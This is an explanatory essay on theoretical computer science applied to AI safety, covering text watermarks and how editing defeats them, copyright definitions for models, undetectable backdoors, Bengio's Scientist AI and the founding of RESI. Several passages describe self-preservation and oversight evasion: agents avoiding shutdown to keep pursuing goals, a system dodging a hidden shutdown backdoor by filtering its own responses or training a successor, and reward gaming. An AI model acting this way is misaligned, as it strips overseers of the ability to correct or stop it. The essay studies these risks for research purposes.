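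Their construction treats text as bits. The key supplies a random number u between 0 and 1 for each position, and the software writes a 1 if u is no greater than the model's probability of a 1. The detector scores ln(1/u) for each 1 and ln(1/(1 − u)) for each 0. Unmarked text again averages 1 per bit, and marked text averages 1 + ln 2 · H, where H is the entropy of that bit. The marked average is about 1.69 when the model gives 0 and 1 equal probability, and about 1.06 when it gives one of them a probability of 99%.

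Using the same u's for every response would bring back the repeats. Christ and colleagues therefore let the model begin each response with truly random choices until it has used λ bits of entropy. A pseudorandom function then combines the key with this opening to produce the u's for the rest. Openings with that much randomness practically never repeat, so the u's practically never repeat either. The detector has no record of where the opening ends, so it tries every possible endpoint. But changing a single word in the opening gives the detector the wrong u's for everything that depends on that opening.

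### Watermarks that survive editing

Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, found a way to make an undetectable watermark that also resists editing. Software that generates text starts from a string of random bits, the seed, and can use it so that each bit of the text tends to match the corresponding bit of the seed. The text is then a noisy copy of the seed, and if the seed is a codeword from an error-correcting code, a detector can recognise it despite the noise. The codewords of an ordinary code share a structure that would show in the text, so Christ and Gunn used a pseudorandom code, whose codewords look random without the key but can be recognised by a key holder even after errors.

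The key in their main construction is a secret list of small groups of positions, chosen so that each group in a codeword contains an even number of ones. The encoder then flips some bits at random. Suppose each group has ten positions, and random errors have flipped 10% of the bits. A group still has an even number of ones about 55% of the time, compared with 50% in unrelated text. Over 10,000 groups, that difference is easy to detect. Someone without the key would have to find the groups, which is believed to be infeasible. This belief rests on the presumed difficulty of learning parity with noise, one of the problems about equations with errors that Goldwasser described in her 2018 lecture.

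Christ and Gunn proved that the watermark survives random substitutions at any fixed rate below one half, provided the text is long and varied enough. The errors include those the model introduces when it is nearly certain of the next bit, because the seed then has little influence. The proof depends on its assumptions being right, and a reviewer pointed out that one assumption in an early version was false for the parameters they had used. They repaired the result by changing the parameters.

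*Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) shows that building a watermark that is both undetectable and robust in effect requires building a pseudorandom code. If a model is supposed to output random bits, an undetectable watermark leaves every output looking random, and a robust one lets the detector recognise the outputs after errors. The watermarked outputs are therefore codewords of a pseudorandom code.

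Deletions and insertions are harder for a watermark to survive than substitutions. Adding one word at the start shifts every later word, so a detector that compares position by position finds no match. Christ and Gunn could handle deletions only if the deletions were random and the text had few repeated words. Golowich and Moitra thought this unrealistic, since earlier words strongly influence later ones. In their scheme, each token points to a position in a hidden codeword, regardless of where the token appears in the text. The detector uses these positions to rebuild an approximate codeword. An inserted word adds a wrong pointer and a deleted word removes a pointer, but the others still point to the right places.

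This made it possible to prove that the watermark resists a constant fraction of insertions, deletions and substitutions, even if an adversary chooses them. The proof uses a weaker cryptographic assumption than Christ and Gunn's, but it requires text with a steady supply of entropy and a large vocabulary that grows with the security parameter. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, and Golowich and Moitra suggest treating short sequences of tokens as single symbols if a model's vocabulary is too small.

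### What no watermark can do, and what companies have deployed

All these guarantees hold only if edits are limited. Barak and five colleagues proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) that no watermark can withstand every attacker. Their theorem assumes that the attacker can judge whether an answer is good, can change it without lowering its quality, and could reach any other good answer through enough such changes. A detector must leave most good answers unflagged, or it would mark human writing as watermarked. An attacker who reaches a roughly random good answer will therefore probably end up with one without a watermark.

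The assumptions are plausible for essays, and become more plausible as models get better at judging text. Christ and colleagues proved a related result, but it covers only undetectable watermarks and assumes unusually generous access to the model. Golowich and Moitra accept these limits. They aim their watermark at "honest" editors and "lazy" cheats, such as a student with an essay due in an hour, because a determined attacker can use another model.

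OpenAI never deployed Aaronson's scheme. One worry, Aaronson said in his late 2025 talk *Theory and AI Alignment*, was that customers would dislike it and move to a competitor. Axios' *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025) reported that Google published its own method for watermarking text in October 2024. Google uses the method in Gemini under the name SynthID, and Aaronson considers it extremely similar to his. But people have to apply to use the detector, and Google has approved few of them, so it does little to help the professors who ask Aaronson how to catch cheating students.

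Some legislatures now require companies to mark generated content. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way, as robustly as is technically feasible. This requirement was originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market more time. California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text, and a 2025 amendment postponed its start to 2 August 2026.

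### A mathematical definition of copyright protection

Samuelson had spoken about copyright law at the 2023 workshop. Nikhil Vyas, Sham Kakade and Barak had proposed a mathematical standard that same year, in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*. A court looking for infringement usually asks whether the accused had access to the work. For each copyrighted work C, Vyas and colleagues imagine a model, safe_C, whose makers trained it without C. Any resemblance between its output and C is a coincidence. A model p is near access-free, with a bound of k bits, if for every work C, prompt x and output y

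p(y | x) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(y | x).

Summing this inequality over all the outputs that count as copies of C shows that the model is at most 2^k times as likely to copy C as the safe model, which never saw it. If the safe model would produce a copy by chance once in a billion responses and k is 10, the real model produces one at most about once in a million. If k is 30, the real model could copy C every time without violating the bound.

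Vyas and colleagues also showed how to build such a model. Their method divides the training data in two so that each copyrighted work is in only one half, and trains a model on each half. For every possible output, it takes the smaller of the two models' probabilities, then scales the results to add up to 1. For example, if the first model has memorised a poem, it might output the poem 40% of the time and each of two ordinary answers 30% of the time. The second model, which was not trained on the poem, might output each ordinary answer half the time. The smaller probabilities are 0, 0.3 and 0.3, so the combined model never outputs the poem and gives each ordinary answer half the time. The scaling multiplies probabilities by 1/0.6, so k is log₂(1/0.6), or about 0.74 bits. The bound gets worse as the two models' probabilities differ more, and the method needs two good models.

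Niva Elkin-Koren and colleagues objected to near access-freeness in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (2023). Like differential privacy, it limits how much one item in the training data can affect the output. The goal of privacy law may be for a person's record to leave no trace, but copyright law is meant to let people learn from published works. It protects an author's expression but leaves facts and ideas free to use, and it permits some copying, such as quotation in a review. A model could therefore break the mathematical rule without breaking the law. This is a strong objection to using the definition as a legal test for infringement, but a company could still use it as a cautious engineering standard.

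The standard can also be too weak. In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025), Cohen proves that a near access-free model can still let a user copy a work word for word, because the bound applies to each response separately. For example, a model might correctly tell a user any single bit of a novel's text file. A model that had never seen the novel would guess each bit right half the time, so the first model is only twice as likely to give the correct answer, and k is just 1. But a user who asks for every bit in turn gets the whole novel.

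Cohen's alternative considers the user as well as the model. It compares what happens in reality with a "clean room", where the same user works with a model trained without the copyrighted work. Someone who would be unlikely to copy the work in the clean room should be unlikely to copy it in reality. Cohen proved that differential privacy gives this protection, provided that each work's protected expression appears in only one training record. For a single work, the definition of differential privacy directly gives

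P(copying) ≤ e^ε · P(copying in the clean room) + δ.

The condition is hard to satisfy because popular works appear on the web in many copies and excerpts, so removing one record leaves the others in place. Private training can also require far more data, as Goldwasser warned in 2018. But the theorem connects copyright to a guarantee that theorists had studied for almost twenty years, including at the institute's program in 2019.

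### Trust in models and evidence for policy

Shafer's subject, undetectable backdoors, bears on how far anyone can trust a model from someone else. The 2022 result by Goldwasser and colleagues suggested that a seller could hide a trigger that buyers would be unable to find even with full access to the model. Aaronson proposed using such backdoors for safety by having developers hide a shutdown command in a powerful AI system, which would then be unable to find the command in its own parameters. He later noted that Gunn, Christ and Neekon Vafa had found technical problems in the 2022 paper. A simpler problem is that the system might get around the backdoor without finding it, by filtering out its own shutdown responses or training a successor that lacks the command.

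Dawn Song, a computer security researcher at Berkeley, argued for basing AI policy on evidence, a case she set out with Rishi Bommasani, Arora and others in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024). They thought that experts' disagreement about the risks of AI was holding back good policy, and that researchers should work to reduce that disagreement. Their proposal calls for better study of the risks, more transparency from developers, monitoring for harm after release, research on defences, and efforts to bring a divided research community together.

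A central idea is marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what people could already do. If a model gives instructions for making a poison, for example, its marginal risk depends on how much those instructions add to what a search engine or a library would have provided. The concept helps regulators avoid restricting models for harms that would happen anyway, but it is less useful for unprecedented dangers, such as a system that acts against its developers, because there is little to compare them with.

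In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned of the danger of waiting for more evidence before regulating AI. They pointed out that companies hold much of the evidence and that industries have often called for more research to delay regulation. They argued that governments should first pass rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to document and report risks. Song and her co-authors also want more transparency, so the two groups disagree mainly about what governments should do before they have the evidence.

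## From workshops to AI safety research, 2025–2026

In the spring half of the special year, the institute took up the problem of how to keep an AI system safe once it is more capable than the people supervising it, which earlier events had only touched on. The workshop "Safety-Guaranteed LLMs" ran in Berkeley from 14 to 18 April 2025. Its organisers were Vazirani, Siva Reddy of McGill University, Sasha Rush of Cornell, and Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, a Turing Award winner who helped to develop deep learning. IVADO called the workshop's flavour "futuristic" in *Safety-Guaranteed LLMs* (2025) and offered two theoretical views of the problem.

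In the reinforcement-learning view, a model is an agent that chooses actions to earn reward, and the danger is that it earns the reward in ways nobody intended. Michael Cohen of Berkeley spoke about the risk of human extinction from advanced agents of this kind. In the Bayesian view, a model assigns probabilities to rival explanations of what it has observed and revises them as evidence arrives. The main worry is that those probabilities may be inaccurate.

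Some talks continued work theorists had already begun. Jacob Hilton of ARC spoke about estimating the probability of failure from a model's internals, the approach Christiano had outlined in 2023. Georgios Piliouras and Geoffrey Irving, of the UK's AI Security Institute, have worked on debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge. Goldwasser's Thursday talk was called "What Can Theory of Cryptography Tell us About AI Safety".

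IVADO sent 32 professors and students from across Canada and published their impressions in *Ensuring the Future of Safe AI* (2025). They recalled that members of the public had interrupted one talk to demand a complete stop to AI development. They also credited Goldwasser and Irving with "complementary perspectives on provable safety guarantees" that encouraged participants to connect AI safety with cryptography. IVADO was a co-organiser, and its favourable account names nobody who changed their research as a result.

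### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio gave the week's main public lecture on the Tuesday, in a series named after Karp. He presented a proposal from *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which he and his co-authors had published two months earlier. They argue that the danger comes from combining great intelligence with goals. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it could not achieve the goal afterwards. Training a model to imitate people does not solve this, because people deceive each other and want to survive. They therefore propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events without having goals of its own.

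The system has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine answers questions by weighing those theories. To judge whether an action would cause harm, it would compute

P(harm | action, data) = Σ P(theory | data) · P(harm | theory, action),

where the sum runs over all the theories. Suppose an AI agent wants to delete some hospital files. One theory, with a probability of 90%, is that the files are duplicates, in which case the chance of harm is 0.1%. The other is that doctors still need them, in which case it is 50%. The total is about 5%. A guardrail with a limit of 1% would block the deletion, but a system that relied only on the likelier theory would allow it.

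The Scientist AI would treat what people write as evidence about the writers, not as fact. If it read a page claiming that the moon landings were faked, it should learn that somebody wrote this and try to explain why. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares it to a psychologist who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

Even a system without goals can affect the world through its predictions, as when an election forecast changes how people vote. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system to predict what would happen in a world where it did not exist or had no influence. They also design its training to have a single best solution, which the system should approach as it gets more computing power. They hope this will reverse the usual pattern, in which more computing power makes an agent more dangerous.

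That guarantee holds only in the limit, so it doesn't establish how far any particular network's answers are from the ideal ones. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that someone could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it how to reach a goal and telling it the results of each step. They would rely on technical guardrails, security measures and law to prevent this.

After the lecture, Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is developing the idea. 80,000 Hours' *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026) reports two objections from critics. The method may be less solid in practice than in theory, and it may arrive too late because matching the leading models is so expensive. The cost matters even if the Scientist AI is only a guardrail, since a much weaker model might not understand what a stronger agent's plan would do.

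### Goldwasser after the directorship

Goldwasser remained at the institute as research director of its Resilience pod, a group studying resilience in "Brain, Natural, and Algorithmic Systems". She also directs the Berkeley Neuro-AI Resilience Center with Daniela Kaufer, and the two groups hosted the centre's first event together. Daniel Jackson of MIT spoke there about resilience in people's lives, so the subject is much broader than AI safety.

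Her lectures stayed closer to her earlier case for cryptography in machine learning. In March 2025 she told an Oxford audience that she had given a version of the talk five or six years before, without most of the results (University of Oxford transcript, 2025). On the Monday and Tuesday of the April workshop, she gave two lectures called *Trust and Distrust in ML* at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The first lecture's title still included privacy, verification and robustness.

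That autumn she, Shafer and the cryptographers Yael Kalai and Vinod Vaikuntanathan ran a reading group on machine learning and cryptography at MIT. Vafa, who had helped find the problems in the 2022 backdoor paper, presented a new result there showing that, for a large class of deep networks, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor and still produce weights with almost the same distribution as those of an honestly trained network. No test of the weights could then reliably detect the backdoor, even with unlimited computing power.

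Grzegorz Głuch, a postdoctoral researcher at the institute who works with Goldwasser, presented three results. The first is that filters that examine only a model's inputs and outputs cannot be enough for alignment, which Głuch takes as an argument for giving auditors access to the weights. The second, which he proved with Goldwasser, is that for some tasks detecting a hostile input is strictly harder than using extra computation to correct the model's answer. The third is a theorem about what must be possible for any task that a classifier can learn.

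### A watermark, a defence or an attack

In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) prove that every such task has at least one of a watermark, an adversarial defence or a transferable attack. Goldwasser is not one of the four authors, but their definitions use an exchange between a verifier and a prover, as in the interactive proofs she helped to invent. Let ε be the error rate that a well-trained classifier can achieve on the task, say 1%.

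A watermark here is a way to recognise a stolen model, not a hidden signal in text. The owner trains a classifier with an error rate of at most ε and prepares a set of test questions. For the watermark to work, a thief who has the model but limited computing power must get more than a fraction 2ε of the questions wrong. A rival with as much computing power as the owner must be able to train a model independently that has an error rate of at most 2ε on them. The thief must also be unable to tell the questions from ordinary inputs. In 2018, Goldwasser had described a simple related scheme in which the owner plants a few wrong answers.

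An adversarial defence consists of a classifier and a test that flags suspicious batches of inputs but must let ordinary ones through. If an attacker with limited computing power sends a batch, either the test flags it or the classifier gets at most a 7ε fraction of it wrong.

A transferable attack is a batch of inputs that looks ordinary but pushes the error rate of every defender with a given amount of computing power above 2ε, even though that much power is enough to train a good classifier. The attacker does not need to see the defender's model.

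The proof uses a game between Alice and Bob. Alice chooses a program that produces a classifier and a batch of inputs. Bob chooses a program that receives both and either answers the inputs or flags the batch. Roughly, Alice wins if the batch looks ordinary and Bob gets too many of the inputs wrong. There are finitely many programs of a given size, and one player's gain is the other's loss. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that each player in such a game has a best strategy, which here may be to choose at random among several programs.

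If Bob's best strategy usually wins, he can turn it into a defence by training his own classifier and running the strategy on every batch. He flags a batch if the strategy flags it or if the strategy's answers differ too often from the classifier's. When he doesn't flag a batch, the strategy's answers are mostly right and the classifier's answers mostly match them, so the classifier is mostly right too.

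If Alice's best strategy usually wins, it produces batches that Bob cannot handle. She has a watermark if somebody with more computing power, who trains a model from scratch, could answer those batches. Otherwise, they defeat that stronger opponent too, and she has a transferable attack.

The best strategy might mix an astronomical number of programs, but a player can do almost as well with a much shorter list. Running such a strategy takes roughly the square of the opponent's computing power, so a guaranteed defence against an attacker who can perform a billion operations may need about a billion billion.

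The theorem also gives no method for finding the strategies, and searching through all programs of a given size is infeasible. Głuch and colleagues suggest approximate methods using ordinary neural networks as the players. They show that if the VC dimension of the possible rules is bounded, a defence exists even against attackers with unlimited computing power. A transferable attack requires a task that is hard in a cryptographic sense, because such an attack yields two very different sources of data that no efficient test can tell apart.

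The most important limit is that the proof covers only classification. With two possible labels, anyone who can produce the right answer can also check a proposed answer. Writing an essay and judging it are different tasks, so the proof does not apply to language models. Głuch told the reading group that the theorem offers an explanation for why hostile inputs often work on several language models at once. That explanation may be right, but it goes beyond what the theorem proves.

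### Theorists elsewhere

Aaronson has a three-year grant from the funder Coefficient Giving to build a group at the University of Texas at Austin that applies theoretical computer science to alignment, and he did not return to quantum computing full-time when his leave at OpenAI ended. The group may study subjects beyond his work on watermarks, backdoors and ARC's conjecture. When OpenAI recruited him in 2022, its alignment team was most interested in debate, and in whether theorems about interactive proofs could show how a weak but trustworthy judge might get the truth from a much stronger system.

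One of those theorems, IP = PSPACE, gave reason for hope. It implies that a verifier with modest computing power can check who wins a very long game with perfect play, even though working out the answer alone might take longer than the age of the universe. But the verifier needs an exact statement to check, such as "White wins from this position," so it couldn't check a claim like "this policy would be good for the country."

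STOC, one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science, also had a workshop on trustworthy AI in 2026. IVADO followed the Berkeley semester with a workshop on the risks of autonomous AI agents. The Simons Institute continued to cover subjects other than AI safety. In July 2026 it hosted a reunion of cryptographers, which *A Decade in Cryptography Research* (lakshmic5, 2026) describes as a chance to reflect on recent progress in obfuscation, proof systems and secure computation.

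### The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence

On 24 August 2026 Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan and Adam Tauman Kalai announced the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Kalai had left OpenAI's Safety Systems team to start it. The three were already in contact through the MIT reading group, which had discussed Kalai's work with colleagues on why language models state falsehoods. Part of their explanation is that most tests penalise a model for admitting uncertainty, which encourages it to guess.

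RESI bases its case on the history of cryptography. People once designed ciphers by trial and error and patched them when somebody broke them. Then researchers defined security precisely and invented methods, such as public-key encryption and digital signatures, that provably met the definitions under stated assumptions. RESI's founders want to do the same for AI, an approach they call "safe by design". Engineers would specify a safety property, then build a system whose guarantees they could analyse before using it. The founders consider testing crucial for finding failures, but it cannot rule out a whole class of them.

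The founders plan to write definitions, prove what is and isn't achievable, and try promising designs in real systems. Working groups may study topics such as delegation, modular architectures, incentives and legal mechanisms. The founders also want to know whether guarantees still hold when people combine components. Cohen's objection to near access-freeness concerned a failure of this kind. RESI will use AI throughout its research, including to check proofs. Like the Simons Institute, it will have an active visitor programme.

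RESI's answer to whether theory is fast enough begins "It has to be". Its founders argue that fields can move quickly once the right people share a question, that AI tools will speed up the work, and that partial results can help with current systems. The last point is the most convincing, because it doesn't depend on finishing before superintelligence arrives. The precedent is less encouraging, because the theory of interactive proofs dates from the 1980s and PAC verification appeared only in 2020.

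The founders also argue that researchers can study systems that do not yet exist by studying the constraints any such system must satisfy, just as cryptographers worked out what was possible without limiting themselves to the ciphers of their day. This argument is good where a theorem covers every possible adversary, but weaker where the result depends on how a future system is built or trained.

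### Does the analogy with cryptography hold?

Vaikuntanathan had made the general argument in a seminar a month before the announcement. He said cryptography offers ways to reason precisely about "seemingly nebulous ideas such as security, privacy, fairness, and knowledge", and methods that let a weak party reach its goals despite a much stronger adversary (Vaikuntanathan, 2026). Both would be useful for supervising a superintelligent system.

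The definition of secure encryption that Goldwasser and Micali developed in the 1980s shows what the founders have in mind. An eavesdropper chooses two messages of equal length. The sender encrypts one of them, picked at random, and the eavesdropper guesses which. The encryption is secure if, for every efficient eavesdropper,

|P(the guess is right) − 1/2| ≤ negl(λ),

where λ and negl have the same meaning as in the definition of an undetectable watermark. The definition works equally well for a love letter and a bank transfer. Nobody has to decide which secrets matter, because the eavesdropper learns essentially nothing about any of them.

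There is no such shortcut for human values. Goldwasser said of aligning AI with them, "I don't even know what that means" (*Slipping past security targets*, 2025). To Bengio and colleagues, it seems impossible to formally define the difference between right and wrong without listing every case, and they compare the problem to writing laws without loopholes. Their Scientist AI avoids a formal definition by estimating the probability that an action is harmful, but it must then learn what people mean by harm.

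RESI's founders could reply that security also seemed vague until somebody defined it, and that they don't need to define all human values at once. Differential privacy is a good precedent, since it defined one part of privacy exactly without settling what privacy is for. Near access-freeness is a warning, because it is just as exact but fits copyright law badly, and proving that a system meets a definition can't show that the definition is the right one.

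People also build the two kinds of system differently. Cryptographers choose a scheme's parts because they can prove things about them, but a language model's abilities emerge from training, and nobody knows how to prove much about the result. Safe design may therefore require new kinds of AI system. RESI expects companies to have a reason to adopt them, because safety concerns already delay the release of some models.

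The analogy is most promising for properties that don't depend on anyone's values, such as whether an AI system carried out a computation correctly or leaked a record. It helps much less in judging whether the system's advice is good, and a superintelligent system could do great harm through advice alone.

### AI and the security of cryptography

By late 2026 AI was also challenging cryptography's own assumptions. On 30 November Anthropic published findings, made with AI, about encryption based on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Much of the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers is based on lattices. Two days later, after AI companies had privately disclosed other discoveries affecting systems in use, the US National Security Agency urged a faster move to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems.

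Goldwasser responded in Fortune on 4 December with *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She did not think the foundations of cryptography were crumbling. The published attack needs a quantum computer of "astronomical proportions" to threaten current systems, and it applies only to certain lattices with extra algebraic structure. It does not improve on known attacks by ordinary computers against mainstream schemes. She saw AI as a new way to test cryptographic assumptions and find stronger ones.

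She supported closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers, and thought that people who find a weakness should give others time to fix it before making it public. But she opposed slowing the research itself. She argued that cryptography is strong largely because it is open to scrutiny, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. This is a strong argument for looking for weaknesses early. Coordinated disclosure still limits open scrutiny for a time, because most cryptographers cannot check a finding that a company has shared only with governments.

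Goldwasser has a financial interest in the subject, which Fortune disclosed. She co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells products based on homomorphic encryption. Practical forms of that encryption generally rely on structured lattices.
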